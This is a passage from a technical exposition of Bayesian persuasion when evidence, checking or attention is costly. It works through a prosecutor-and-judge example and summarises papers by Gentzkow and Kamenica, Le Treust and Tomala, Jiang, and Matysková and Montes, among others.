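| 0 | 0 | 60% | 0.195 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 57% | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.419 |
| 2 | 0.102 | 50% | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.297 |
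| 5 | 0.213 | 30% | 0.040 | 0.199 | 0.104 |
| 10 | 0.287 | 6% | 0.006 | 0.056 | 0.004 |
| 11.5 or more | none | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the prosecutor ignored the cost of evidence at k = 2 and ran the investigation that is best when evidence is free, he would win convictions in 60% of cases, but his payoff after costs would be only 0.210.

The last row follows from D(0.5‖0.3), the relative entropy for moving the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0.5, which is 0.087 nats. The prosecutor pays least per conviction when the investigation almost never points to guilt and otherwise leaves the judge's belief close to 0.3. Each conviction then costs him about 0.087k. Since a conviction is worth 1 to him, he does not investigate if k exceeds 1/0.087, or about 11.5. The same reasoning gives the lower posterior p at any lower k, because the equation for p can be rewritten as k × D(0.5‖p) = 1.

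The cost of evidence also changes which mistakes the judge makes. When evidence is free, she convicts 30 innocent people out of 100 defendants and never acquits a guilty one. At k = 2, a guilty defendant produces the result g 83% of the time and an innocent one 35% of the time, so she convicts about 25 innocent people and acquits about 5 guilty ones. She makes 30 mistakes either way and minds both kinds equally, so the change doesn't matter to her, but someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal would prefer the costly evidence.

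If cost is measured by residual variance instead of entropy, the condition for the lower posterior becomes 2(0.5 − p)² = 1/k. The prosecutor then buys conclusive proof of innocence at any price up to 2 and convicts 60% of defendants, as he would if evidence were free. He stops investigating at 12.5. These prices can't be compared directly with those in the table because the units differ, but he also responds differently as the price rises. Under residual variance he leaves his investigation unchanged until the price passes 2, whereas under entropy he cuts back at any positive price.

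### Measuring the cost from a reference belief

Gentzkow and Kamenica keep the prior at 0.3 in the example but measure the cost from a reference belief of 0.5. They take the rule for converting the judge's posteriors from the work that became Alonso and Câmara (2016), *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, which studies a sender and receiver who start with different beliefs.

In the reported results, k = 2 gives posteriors of 0.15 and 0.5 and a conviction rate of 43%, while at k = 10 the prosecutor runs no investigation.

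These figures, from the December 2013 draft, seem to rest on a formula with a missing factor. The cost of a signal is an average over its results, and because the cost starts from the reference belief, each result must count with the probability it would have under that belief. Concavification, however, averages with the probabilities under the actual prior. To move from one average to the other, one has to multiply each result's term by

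w = (probability of the result under the reference belief) / (probability of the result under the prior).

This ratio depends only on the posterior. If q(ω) is the posterior probability of state ω, μ₀(ω) its prior probability and μ(ω) its reference probability, Bayes' rule gives

w(q) = Σ q(ω) × μ(ω)/μ₀(ω).

The adjusted payoff at q is then the sender's payoff minus k × w(q) × [H(μ) − H(m(q))], where m(q) is the converted posterior. The draft's formula omits w(q), even though w(q) is the denominator in its rule for converting posteriors. If the prior equals the reference belief, w is 1 everywhere and the omission makes no difference.

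We can check the weights using the investigation that is best when evidence is free. Its cost from a reference belief of 0.5 is 0.257 nats. Result g has a probability of 5/7 under the reference belief and 0.6 under the prior, so its weight is 1.19. Result i has probabilities of 2/7 and 0.4, so its weight is 0.714. The uncertainty removed is 0.082 for g and 0.693 for i. The weighted average is 0.6 × 1.19 × 0.082 + 0.4 × 0.714 × 0.693 = 0.257, which matches the cost. The average would be 0.327 without the weights.

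| Cost measured from | Lower posterior at k = 2 | Convictions at k = 2 | Convictions at k = 10 | Investigation stops at k of about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prior, 0.3 | 0.10 | 50% | 6% | 11.5 |
| A reference belief of 0.5, with the weight | 0.13 | 46% | 1% | 10.2 |
| A reference belief of 0.5, without the weight | 0.15 | 43% | 7% | 12.2 |

The last row matches the draft's figures for k = 2, which is good evidence that the draft's calculation left out the weight. Neither version gives exactly zero convictions at k = 10, though the correct one comes close.

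The mistake matters little to the prosecutor, since aiming for 0.15 instead of 0.13 at k = 2 would lower his payoff after costs only from 0.259 to 0.257. The paper's main result also holds, because each posterior still has a single adjusted height. The mistake could matter more in a model whose prior is far from the reference belief, since the weights then differ more from 1. The formula for the factor in the published article, which Chicago Booth's *Research* page dates to May 2014, is worth checking before use.

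### Who loses when evidence becomes more expensive

A higher price can never help the sender. Gentzkow and Kamenica add that his payoff before costs, which depends on the receiver's decisions, cannot rise either. If the higher price changes his choice of signal, the new signal contains fewer units of whatever he is paying for. He preferred the signal with more units at the old price, even though it cost more, so it must have led the receiver to make decisions that were better for him.

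In the courtroom example, each rise in the price also makes the investigation a garbling of the previous one. This isn't true in general, because a signal can contain fewer nats than another without being a garbling of it if the two are about different things. Gentzkow and Kamenica show only that, when the best signal at each price is unique, the one at the higher price is not strictly more informative than the one at the lower price.

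The effect of the sender's costs on the receiver depends on how far the two agree. If they want the same decisions, she loses when he produces less evidence. In the example of the prosecutor and the judge, the judge neither gains nor loses, because the prosecutor never gives her more evidence than she needs to convict.

The receiver can also gain when evidence is costly, as Gentzkow and Kamenica show with an example in their appendix. The state has an important part, which matters a great deal to the receiver, and a trivial part, which hardly matters to her. On each part she can take a definite action or a neutral one. The sender gets 2 if she stays neutral on the important part and gets the trivial part right, 0 if she stays neutral on both, and 1 otherwise. When evidence is free, he reveals the trivial part completely and nothing about the important one. When evidence is costly, his best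 signal can include some evidence about the important part, because he also avoids his lowest payoff if she acts on that part. She then learns less about the trivial part but more about the important one, and is better off.

The example is contrived, but it suggests a problem with subsidizing trials or audits. A subsidy lets the sender buy more evidence without giving him any reason to choose the evidence the receiver needs.

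### When the limit is capacity instead of money

Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, study a sender who pays nothing for evidence but cannot communicate all of it. Their example is a firm that presents many projects to its investors. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad. Investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they approve a project only if they think the probability that it is good is at least 7/8. The firm wants as many approvals as possible. With no limit on communication, it gets 4/7 of its projects approved (about 57%).

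Now suppose the investors allow time for only one yes-or-no message for every two projects. If the firm presents half its projects as well as it can and ignores the others, it gets 29% approved. It does better by sending one message about each pair, saying "good" whenever both projects are good, never when both are bad, and one time in six when only one is good. After hearing "good", the investors believe each project is good with probability 7/8, so they approve both. This happens for one pair in three, which raises the approval rate to 33%.

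Larger bundles raise the approval rate further, but Le Treust and Tomala prove that it cannot exceed 51.9% however many projects there are. The firm can get as close to this limit as it likes if the series of projects is long enough. To find the limit, they treat each project separately and require that the mutual information between its quality and what the investors hear not exceed the capacity available per project, which here is half a bit. The best posteriors are then 7/8 and 0.095.

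The upper limit holds because a channel can't carry more information than its capacity allows. It is harder to show that the firm can reach this limit. Shannon's coding methods let a receiver recover nearly all of a long series of messages from a limited or noisy channel, but they are designed for a receiver who takes the decoded messages at face value. An investor draws her own conclusions from everything she has heard, so Le Treust and Tomala have to show that her beliefs about almost every project end up close to the intended ones.

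The best signal under a capacity limit is also the best signal for a sender who has unlimited capacity but pays a certain amount per bit. Le Treust and Tomala call this amount the shadow price of capacity. It equals the sender's gain per bit from a small increase in capacity, which is about 0.41 approvals in the example. If instead the firm can send one message per project but each message has a one-in-four chance of arriving reversed, capacity falls to 0.19 bits per project and the shadow price rises to about 1.12. With a single project, that much noise would make persuasion impossible, because no message could raise the investors' belief above 3/4. Over a long series of projects, the firm still gets 29.8% approved.

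For the prosecutor, a price of 2 per nat corresponds to a capacity of 0.100 nats per defendant, or about one yes-or-no message for every seven defendants. If evidence were free but limited to that capacity, he could convict the same 50% over a long list of defendants as when he paid 2 per nat. He would also keep the whole 0.497 instead of losing 0.200 to costs, because the 2 per nat would then be a shadow price, which affects his choice of signal but isn't deducted from his payoff.

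Le Treust and Tomala derive entropy from a limit on messages instead of assuming it, which gives some support to using it for a sender's costs. But like the coding argument for a reader's costs, their derivation covers communicating evidence, not producing it, and it needs a long series of similar cases that the sender is free to bundle.

A sender can also choose differently under a limit on capacity than under a price per bit. In another example, there are two risky projects. One succeeds in the first state and the other in the second, and the investor will back whichever has at least a 7/8 chance of success. With the noisy channel and a long series of such choices, the best signal leaves the investor's belief that the state is the first one at 1/2 most of the time and otherwise moves it to 1/8 or 7/8. She invests 41.3% of the time, compared with 29.8% under the best signal that uses only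 two posteriors. Without a limit on capacity, a sender never needs more posteriors than there are states, but here he needs three for two states. The shadow price of capacity is about 2.19 per bit. The 41.3% rate depends on the limit, because a sender who instead paid that price for each bit would be indifferent between persuading the investor every time and never doing so. At a slightly lower price he would always persuade her, and at a slightly higher one he never would.

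### A sender who already knows something

So far, the sender has known no more than the receiver when he chooses the signal. But a drug company that applies for approval has already run laboratory and animal tests, so a regulator may wonder why it chose a particular trial. Jiang studies this case with two states, good and bad. The sender privately sees a noisy indication of the state, which makes him more or less optimistic, and then publicly chooses an experiment. The receiver updates her belief when she sees his choice and again when she sees the result.

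The first update gives the sender a reason to appear optimistic. In the courtroom, result g leads to a conviction as long as it occurs at most 3/7 as often for innocent defendants as for guilty ones. If the prosecutor's choice of investigation alone raised the judge's belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.4, this limit would rise to 2/3, and he could convict more innocent people. A prosecutor with a weak case would therefore want to choose the same investigation as a prosecutor with a strong case.

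Whether he can do so depends on the cost. Jiang uses the log-likelihood-ratio cost, evaluated at the sender's own belief μ that the state is good. It amounts to

C_g × μ × D(P_G‖P_B) + C_b × (1 − μ) × D(P_B‖P_G),

where P_G and P_B are the distributions of results in the good and bad states, and C_g and C_b are the costs of drawing good and bad news. An optimistic sender expects more good news, so its price matters more to him. Take a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time in either state. With C_g = 0.5 and C_b = 0.1, it costs 0.15 to a sender with a belief of 0.2 and 0.22 to one with a belief of 0.4. If the two prices are swapped, the costs become 0.35 and 0.28, and the test is cheaper for the optimist.

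A model like this has many equilibria because the receiver could interpret an unexpected experiment in many ways. Jiang narrows them down with a standard rule, the D1 criterion. Under this rule, the receiver should not attribute an unexpected experiment to one type of sender if another type would gain from it under a wider range of the receiver's beliefs.

Under this rule, if good news is not too expensive relative to bad, there is exactly one equilibrium in which senders with different beliefs all choose different experiments. This condition holds when the two kinds of news cost the same or when bad news costs more, as in the drug trial. In this equilibrium, every sender except the least optimistic runs a more informative experiment than he would if the receiver knew his belief, to deter less optimistic senders from imitating him. The sender's private knowledge therefore leads the receiver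 to learn more.

If good news is sufficiently expensive, a sender's private knowledge can lead to worse evidence. Jiang gives the example of an entrepreneur who pays engineers a bonus for each feature they get to work. The more confident she is in the technology, the more she expects to pay in bonuses for a thorough demonstration, so the most confident entrepreneur may not be the one most willing to commission it. Entrepreneurs with different beliefs may then choose the same prototype, and in some of these equilibria the investor learns less than she would from an entrepreneur with no private knowledge. This would help explain why investors pay for their own due diligence, which is puzzling if private knowledge always leads to better evidence.

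The sender's private knowledge can reduce what the receiver learns, but the result does not show that it usually does, because several equilibria may survive the D1 criterion and the receiver does badly in only some of them. The result also depends on the experiment being costly. In the earlier models of free experiments that Jiang builds on, more optimistic senders always have the stronger incentive to provide information. The log-likelihood-ratio cost is not essential, since pairs of senders with different beliefs may also choose the same experiment under an entropy cost.

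### When lying is what costs money

The sender may also bear a cost when he reports the result of an investigation. Nguyen and Tan study persuasion with costly messages, and a version of the prosecutor's problem shows that such a cost can have very different effects from the cost of producing evidence. Suppose that evidence is free but only the prosecutor sees the result, and that reporting g when the result was i costs him c, perhaps in the effort of forging a document or the risk of being caught.

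If c is 1 or more, a conviction is not worth a forgery, so the prosecutor reports honestly and wins convictions against 60% of defendants, as he would with full commitment. If c is 0.5 and the judge always convicts after g, he will forge g every time he sees i, and she will learn nothing from his reports. But after an honest g from his best investigation, her belief is 0.5 and she is indifferent, so she may be willing to convict only half the time. Forgery then gains him nothing on average, so he can report honestly and win convictions against 30% of defendants. That is the most he can achieve, because if any report gave him a better than even chance of a conviction, he would make it whatever he had found, and she would learn nothing from it.

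His payoff in the best equilibrium is therefore 0.6c for any c up to 1. Charging for evidence always hurts the prosecutor if he was acquiring any, but he is better off when forgery is expensive, because the cost of forgery substitutes for the commitment he lacks.

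## Finding the best signal when the receiver can gather her own evidence

A sender who pays for evidence, or who reports it under a threat of punishment, still controls everything the receiver can learn. A judge who can order her own test is harder to persuade, because she may respond to the prosecutor's evidence by checking it instead of reaching a verdict. *Bayesian persuasion with costly information acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2023) adds this option to the model in which evidence is free for the sender to produce.

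The sender moves first and chooses a signal at no cost. The receiver sees the result and, before acting, can acquire any further signal about the state at a uniformly posterior-separable cost scaled by λ. Her interim belief is the one she holds after seeing the sender's evidence but before gathering any of her own. The proofs and examples here come from the working paper, Matysková and Montes (2021), *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*. The journal article keeps its main results.

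### Why the receiver need not buy anything

The model always has an equilibrium in which the receiver gathers no evidence. To see why, suppose that one of the sender's results would lead the receiver to gather some. Once she has it, she will not want more. Under a uniformly posterior-separable cost, learning in two steps costs the same on average as learning in one. So if further evidence were worth its cost at one of the beliefs she might reach, she would have done better to include it in the evidence she originally chose to gather.

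The sender can therefore supply the evidence himself, since his signals are free and can produce any distribution of beliefs that averages to the prior. If a signal would lead the receiver to gather more evidence, he can replace it with signals that give her the information she would have gathered. She reaches the same beliefs with the same probabilities and takes the same actions, so his payoff doesn't change. She has no reason to gather more evidence at those beliefs, and she saves the cost of gathering it herself.

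Suppose the judge can gather her own evidence at a cost of λ = 1 per nat, and the prosecutor runs the investigation that would be best if she couldn't. In 60% of cases, it leaves her belief in guilt at 0.5. She no longer convicts at that belief but gathers evidence that moves it to 0.27 or 0.73 with equal probability. She convicts only at 0.73, so the overall conviction rate is 30%. The prosecutor could get the same rate without the judge gathering any evidence if his own investigation produced beliefs of 0, 0.27 and 0.73 in 40%, 30% and 30% of cases.

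The judge acquits when her belief in guilt is 0.27, so the prosecutor gains nothing from the suspicion that remains about those defendants. He can raise the conviction rate to 41%, the highest he can achieve, by splitting that group into defendants whom the evidence clears completely and others for whom her belief is 0.73.

The proof shows that there is an equilibrium in which the receiver buys no evidence, but it doesn't rule out others. If the sender is indifferent between supplying the evidence and leaving the receiver to buy it, there can also be equilibria in which the receiver buys it and is worse off because she pays. With two states and two actions, Matysková and Montes rule out such equilibria whenever the sender gains from persuasion.

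The argument also works only if the sender's evidence is free. A prosecutor who pays for his own tests might prefer to let the judge do some of the checking and pay for it herself.

In this model, free evidence completely crowds out costly evidence. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* tests this effect in the laboratory. In the example, judges' power to order their own tests lowers the conviction rate from 60% to 41% even though they never use it, so an observer who saw only that they ordered no tests might miss its effect.

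### The beliefs at which she acts at once

Since the sender can avoid any belief that would make the receiver buy evidence, he only has to consider the others. Each action has a non-learning region, which consists of the interim beliefs at which the receiver takes that action immediately because further evidence isn't worth its cost. Under an entropy cost, the belief μ is in the non-learning region of action a if, for every other action a′,

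Σ μ(ω) × e^([u(a′, ω) − u(a, ω)]/λ) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over the states ω and u is the receiver's payoff before costs.

The difference in the exponent is what she would gain in state ω by taking a′ instead of a. Because the exponential function gets steeper as it rises, a large possible gain counts for more than an equally likely loss of the same size. She may therefore want to check even when a is clearly the better action on average. When λ is very large, e^(x/λ) is close to 1 + x/λ, and the inequality requires only that a be at least as good as a′ on average, which is the ordinary condition for choosing a when no further evidence is available.

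The judge gains 1 by switching from conviction to acquittal if the defendant is innocent, and loses 1 if he is guilty. If μ is her belief in his guilt, she therefore convicts without checking when

μe^(−1/λ) + (1 − μ)e^(1/λ) ≤ 1,

which simplifies to μ ≥ e^(1/λ)/(1 + e^(1/λ)). At λ = 1 this threshold is 0.73. By symmetry, she acquits without checking at any belief up to 0.27, and between the two she checks.

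Matysková (2018), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Information Acquisition*, an earlier version of the work, derived the same threshold for a shopper deciding whether to buy a music CD. The seller can let her listen to a song, and she can then search the internet for more information. The person guessing the coin also stopped reading at this level of accuracy. To win a conviction, the prosecutor has to make the judge as sure of guilt as she would have become by checking for herself if she had started out thinking guilt and innocence equally likely.

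### Solving for the signal in five steps

Within a non-learning region, the receiver always takes the same action, so the sender's expected payoff is a linear function of her belief. He therefore loses nothing by replacing a belief inside the region with a mixture of beliefs at its corners. Matysková and Montes use this to show that some best signal leads only to corners, and to no more of them than there are states. Under an entropy cost, the inequalities are linear in the belief, so the regions have straight edges and a finite number of corners. The sender's problem then takes five steps:

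1. For each action, find the corners of its non-learning region. With n states, a corner is a belief at which n − 1 independent constraints hold exactly. The constraints are the inequalities above and the requirement that each probability lie between 0 and 1.
2. List every set of at most n corners that can be averaged to give the prior.
3. For each set, work out the probabilities that make the corners average to the prior.
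4. At each corner, calculate the sender's expected payoff from the action the receiver takes there. If two regions share the corner, use the action he prefers.
5. Calculate the sender's average payoff for each set and choose the highest.

At λ = 1, the judge's two regions run from 0 to 0.27 and from 0.73 to 1, so there are four corners. The prior of 0.3 lies between the two corners in four of the possible pairs.

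| Posteriors | Convictions |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.73 | 41% |
| 0 and 1 | 30% |
| 0.27 and 0.73 | 7% |
| 0.27 and 1 | 4% |

The judge would choose posteriors of 0.27 and 0.73 if the prosecutor produced no evidence. The prosecutor's best signal produces posteriors of 0 and 0.73, so the judge still never acquits a guilty defendant.

With two states, concavification would have given the same answer. The algorithm becomes useful with three or more states, where concavification would require solving the receiver's learning problem at infinitely many beliefs. The algorithm also solves the problem in which the receiver can't gather evidence, with the inequalities that apply when λ is very large.

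For costs other than entropy, a best signal still leads only to beliefs at extreme points of the regions, but with three or more states the regions may have curved edges and therefore infinitely many extreme points. Whether a best signal exists can also depend on the cost. *Existence of equilibria in persuasion games with costly information acquisition* (Montes, 2025) studies games among rationally inattentive players and gives an example with a uniformly posterior-separable cost in which the sender has no best signal. A stronger version of uniform posterior separability guarantees that one exists.

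### What the judge gains from being able to check

The prosecutor's best signal moves the judge's belief to 0 or to the conviction threshold. The conviction rate is therefore 0.3 divided by the threshold.

| Price of checking λ | Belief needed to convict | Convictions | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking impossible | 0.50 | 60% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 55% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 48% | 82% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 41% | 89% |
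| 0.5 | 0.88 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 31% | 99% |

Out of 100 defendants, the judge convicts 30 innocent people if she can't check and 11 if she can check at λ = 1. She convicts all 30 guilty defendants in both cases, whereas some of the guilty went free when the prosecutor had to pay for evidence.

Most of the judge's benefit from being able to gather evidence comes from the threat that she will do so. Suppose λ is 1. If the prosecutor produced no evidence, the judge would gather a little of her own, and her payoff after costs would rise from 0.700 to only 0.702. When the prosecutor is trying to persuade her, being able to gather evidence raises her payoff from 0.700 to 0.890, even though she gathers none.

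The threat that the judge will check constrains the prosecutor even when the information cost λ is too high for her to check on her own initiative. At λ = 2, a judge with a belief of 0.3 would acquit without checking. But she would check if the prosecutor raised her belief to 0.5, so he has to raise it to 0.62 to keep her from doing so. The threat works only if she can find out things he left out of his file.

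The choice of cost function affects how much the prosecutor has to reveal. If λ is the cost of a unit of residual variance instead of a nat, the threshold is 0.5 + 1/(4λ). It reaches 1 at λ = 0.5, so the prosecutor has to reveal the whole truth whenever λ ≤ 0.5. Under an entropy cost, he can always mislead to some extent, but only slightly when λ is small.

### Who gains when checking becomes cheaper

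Lowering the receiver's cost of gathering evidence never helps the sender. If she would act at once when evidence costs λ, she would also do so at a higher cost, because acting at once still costs nothing and every alternative costs more. The non-learning regions therefore cannot shrink as λ rises, and the sender can still use every signal he could use before. When λ falls, some of these signals may lead her to gather evidence, and he can no longer use them.

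The judge gained from a lower price of checking, and Matysková and Montes show that in problems with two states and two actions, a lower price never hurts the receiver. Their result assumes that the sender gains from persuasion at every price and that certain ties in his payoffs do not occur. If he and the receiver want the same action in each state, he reveals everything at any price, so a change in the price doesn't affect her. If he wants one action whatever the state, as the prosecutor does, he has to make a stronger case for it when the price is lower. The assumption that he gains from persuasion excludes the remaining case, in which the two want opposite actions in each state, because he then does best to reveal nothing when the price is low enough.

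With more actions, lowering the receiver's cost of gathering evidence can also hurt her. This can happen with just two states and three actions, even if the sender cares only about which action the receiver takes. Matysková and Montes give no general condition for when she gains or loses, so their examples show that harm is possible but not how common it is.

### The extreme receiver and the conservative sender

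Their main example of harm has two equally likely states, −1 and 1, and five actions, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The state can be thought of as the direction in which a policy should move, and the action as how far to move it. The receiver's payoff is −(2ω − a)² and the sender's is −(ω − a)², so they agree about the direction but not the distance. If both knew that the state was 1, the receiver would choose 2 and the sender would want her to choose 1. At the prior, both prefer 0.

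If the receiver can't gather her own evidence, the sender's best signal makes her sure enough to move in one direction but not to go to the extreme. It leaves her belief that the state is 1 at either 1/8 or 7/8. At 1/8 she is indifferent between actions −2 and −1 and takes −1, which he prefers. At 7/8 she takes action 1. In both cases she moves in the wrong direction with probability 1/8.

Now suppose she can check at λ = 15. If the sender still left her belief at 1/8, she would gather more evidence. A little over half the time, this evidence would lower her belief to 0.098, where she would choose −2. Otherwise, it would raise her belief to 0.156, where she would choose −1. To prevent her from checking, the sender has to leave her less certain, so he aims for beliefs of 0.156 and 0.844 instead.

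As the price falls further, he has to reveal still less. The lower of his two target beliefs is

e^(7/λ) × (e^(1/λ) − 1) / (e^(8/λ) − 1),

which increases as λ falls, while the upper one falls by the same amount.

| Price of checking λ | Sender's target beliefs | Wrong direction | Sender's payoff | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking impossible | 0.125 and 0.875 | 12.5% | −0.50 | −2.00 |
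| 15 | 0.156 and 0.844 | 15.6% | −0.62 | −2.25 |
| 10 | 0.173 and 0.827 | 17.3% | −0.69 | −2.38 |
| 6 | 0.208 and 0.792 | 20.8% | −0.83 | −2.67 |
| Below about 5.997 | 0 and 1 | 0% | −1.00 | 0 |

As the price of checking falls to about 6, both the sender and the receiver become worse off. The receiver never pays to check, so her loss comes entirely from acting on less information. She would do better if she could promise never to check, but the promise wouldn't be credible. If the sender believed it and left the receiver's belief at 1/8, she would want to check.

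Once the cost of checking falls just below 6, the receiver never chooses −1 or 1 without checking, whatever her belief, and when she checks, she always learns enough to choose an extreme action. The sender can no longer get a moderate action, so the best he can do is help her pick the right extreme by revealing everything. Her payoff jumps from its lowest value to its highest. A small subsidy for checking could therefore hurt this receiver even though a large one would help her.

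If the roles are reversed, with a conservative receiver and an extreme sender, the sender reveals everything at every price. The receiver never goes beyond −1 or 1, however sure she is. The sender would like her to go further, but he can only make sure that she moves in the right direction.

### Where the no-buying result fails

The proof that the receiver need not gather any evidence herself depends on her cost function. If she would stop at some belief after gathering her own evidence, she must also stop there when the sender's evidence led her to it. This holds under a uniformly posterior-separable cost because her willingness to learn more depends only on her current belief, not on how she reached it.

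Matysková and Montes show that the sender can't always replace the receiver's own evidence-gathering with a more informative signal if the price of a nat falls as she becomes better informed, perhaps because she then knows where to look or whom to ask. In their example, she chooses among three actions, and the price falls from 3 to 1.5 as her belief rises from 0.55 to 0.88. The sender's best signal leaves her belief at 0 or at about 0.75. At 0.75 she pays for more evidence, which moves her belief to 0.19 or 0.81, and then she acts. If the sender's signal took her straight to 0.19 or 0.81 instead, she would face a lower price at 0.81 than at 0.75, so she would gather more evidence there and sometimes end up taking the action he likes least.

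The result can also fail if the receiver can't choose which signal to buy. Suppose the judge has access to only one test, which gives the right answer 80% of the time whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, for a fixed fee of 0.01. She is willing to run it when the probability she assigns to guilt is between 0.21 and 0.79. The prosecutor's best signal leaves her at one of those two beliefs. At 0.79 she convicts without running the test. At 0.21, which occurs in 84% of cases, she pays for the test and convicts if the result points to guilt, since her belief then rises to just over 0.5. The test points to guilt for one innocent defendant in five, and the prosecutor benefits from these errors. A judge who could buy any signal could choose a different error rate.

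If the fee rises above about 0.064, the prosecutor does better to prevent testing by producing more evidence of his own. The judge then gains from the higher fee because she receives better evidence and no longer pays for the test. She can also gain from a less accurate test.

| Test available to the judge | Prosecutor's target beliefs | Convictions | Judge's payoff after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
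| 80% accurate, fee 0.01 | 0.21 and 0.79 | 43% | 0.79 |
| 80% accurate, fee 0.07 | 0 and 0.73 | 41% | 0.89 |
| 70% accurate, fee 0.01 | 0 and 0.69 | 43% | 0.87 |

Because the courtroom has only two states and two actions, the judge would always gain from cheaper checking with a flexible signal, but she may not with the fixed test. The prosecutor loses from a higher fee while he is relying on her to run the fixed test, whereas a higher cost of checking could never hurt him with flexible signals.

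*Testing, Disclosure and Approval* (Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier, 2020) studies this problem for certifiers, who decide on applications using both the applicant's disclosures and their own tests. An applicant may disclose less because the certifier can't commit in advance to how much she will test. Given a choice between two tests, the certifier may prefer to commit to the more expensive or less accurate one. Matysková and Montes attribute this to the rigidity of the test, which the applicant can exploit, whereas the harm in their own five-action example comes from the sender's efforts to prevent further learning.

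The right model depends on what information the receiver can buy. The certifier model better fits a regulator who can either run a standard laboratory test at a fixed fee or run no test. The flexible-receiver model better fits an investor who can ask a consultant to investigate any question in as much depth as she likes, provided the consultant's fee is roughly proportional to the expected fall in her uncertainty.

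## Finding the best signal when the receiver pays to read it

A judge with no laboratory or investigators can learn only what is in the prosecutor's file. She can't check his evidence, but she may skim the file or leave it unread. Doctors are in a similar position when drug companies send them material. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2019) cites an estimate that a doctor would need 600 hours to skim one month's research relevant to general practice. A doctor may therefore read only an article's title, its first few pages, or its nontechnical parts. The company isn't allowed to falsify its results, but it can take these shortcuts into account when choosing what to publish.

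*Persuasion under costly learning* (Wei, 2021) studies a sender facing a reader of this kind, with two states and two actions, as in the courtroom.

### Files the judge will read in full

The prosecutor commits to a signal, which is the design of his investigation, at no cost to himself. The judge knows the design and decides how closely to read the results. She pays λ for each nat she learns about the defendant's guilt, and then gives her verdict.

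The judge's reading is a garbling of the file. Suppose the file contains one of two results, i or g, and an attentive judge would assign guilt a probability of p after i or q after g. By reading less carefully, she can end up with any beliefs between p and q that average to the prior, but none outside that range.

The investigation that is best under free attention doesn't help the prosecutor here. The judge gains nothing from convicting at a belief of 0.5, so at any positive λ she doesn't read the file and acquits everyone.

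Jain and Whitmeyer take two simplifications from an earlier version of Wei's paper. The prosecutor can limit himself to files that the judge will read in full. If she would only skim a file, he could give her the skimmed version instead, and she would reach the same beliefs with the same effort. He also needs at most two results, because the judge has only two verdicts and wouldn't spend effort telling apart two results that lead to the same one.

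### The condition for full attention

We can find out which files the judge will read in full by considering a small lapse in her attention. She reads carefully but occasionally mistakes a g for an i, and so acquits a defendant she would have convicted.

At belief q, convicting is right with probability q and acquitting with probability 1 − q, so each lapse costs her 2q − 1 on average. It also saves attention. After a few lapses, the pile of results she treats as i contains a small share of g's, and the belief that fits the whole pile is still very close to p. The attention needed to pick the g's out again is the average relative entropy between the beliefs after sorting and the belief before it. For each g, this is D(q‖p). For the i's it is negligible, because their belief hardly moves. So each lapse saves D(q‖p) nats, and the judge prefers not to lapse if

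2q − 1 ≥ λD(q‖p).

She could also make the opposite mistake, taking an occasional i for a g. The same reasoning gives

1 − 2p ≥ λD(p‖q).

Together these conditions guarantee full attention. On each side of 0.5, the judge's payoff after attention costs is a concave function of her belief, so if a small lapse in attention doesn't raise this payoff, a large one doesn't either.

Only the first condition constrains the prosecutor. It requires q to be above 0.5, so g must be strong enough that the judge gains from convicting. It also requires p to be above 0, because D(q‖p) goes to infinity as p approaches 0. The second condition holds as a strict inequality at all the solutions below.

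### Solving for the best file

The prosecutor wants g to occur as often as possible. With a prior of 0.3, its probability is (0.3 − p)/(q − p), which rises when either belief falls. He would like both to be low, but the first condition prevents this because a lower q makes g less valuable to the judge and a lower p means it takes more effort to pick out.

In practice he chooses only q, because the judge's reading determines p. Even if he filed conclusive proof of innocence whenever he could, so that a careful reader's belief after i would be 0, the judge would read only closely enough to reach the p at which the first condition holds exactly. She would end up with the same beliefs as if he had filed the weaker evidence himself. The best signal can therefore be found by solving 2q − 1 = λD(q‖p) for p at each q above 0.5, calculating the conviction rate, and choosing the q with the highest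 rate.

At λ = 0.25, the calculation looks like this:

| Belief after g (q) | Belief after i (p) | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | file unread | 0% |
| 0.55 | 0.16 | 36% |
| 0.615 | 0.08 | 41% |
| 0.70 | 0.04 | 39% |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 29% |

If g makes guilt only slightly more likely than innocence, the judge ignores the file. As g becomes stronger evidence of guilt, she reads more closely and misses fewer g's, which at first brings more convictions. But a stronger g is also rarer, and once the probability of guilt given g exceeds 0.615, the prosecutor loses more convictions from that rarity than he gains from her closer reading.

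Repeating this for other values of λ gives the full solution.

| Price of attention λ | Beliefs after i and g | Convictions | Judge is right | Judge's payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0.50 | 60% | 70% | 0.700 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 and 0.54 | 54% | 74% | 0.731 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 and 0.56 | 50% | 76% | 0.743 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 and 0.62 | 41% | 79% | 0.751 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 and 0.67 | 28% | 80% | 0.734 |
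| 0.75 | 0.22 and 0.69 | 17% | 77% | 0.714 |
| 1 | 0.27 and 0.70 | 7% | 73% | 0.702 |
| 1.18 or more | file unread | 0% | 70% | 0.700 |

Persuasion stops once the cost of reading is so high that the judge wouldn't read even a file that contained the whole truth. Under an entropy cost, she acquits without further thought at any belief up to 1/(1 + e^(1/λ)). This limit reaches the prior of 0.3 when λ is 1/ln(7/3), or about 1.18.

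The prosecutor never gains when attention becomes more burdensome for the judge (a higher λ). If she reads a file in full at one λ, she would also read it in full at any lower λ, so lowering λ can only add to his options.

In the free model, the prosecutor relies on the judge to break the tie in his favour when her belief is exactly 0.5. That assumption is unnecessary here because her belief after g is above 0.5, so she strictly prefers to convict. She also strictly prefers reading the file in full to any other way of reading it.

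### Why the judge gains and then loses

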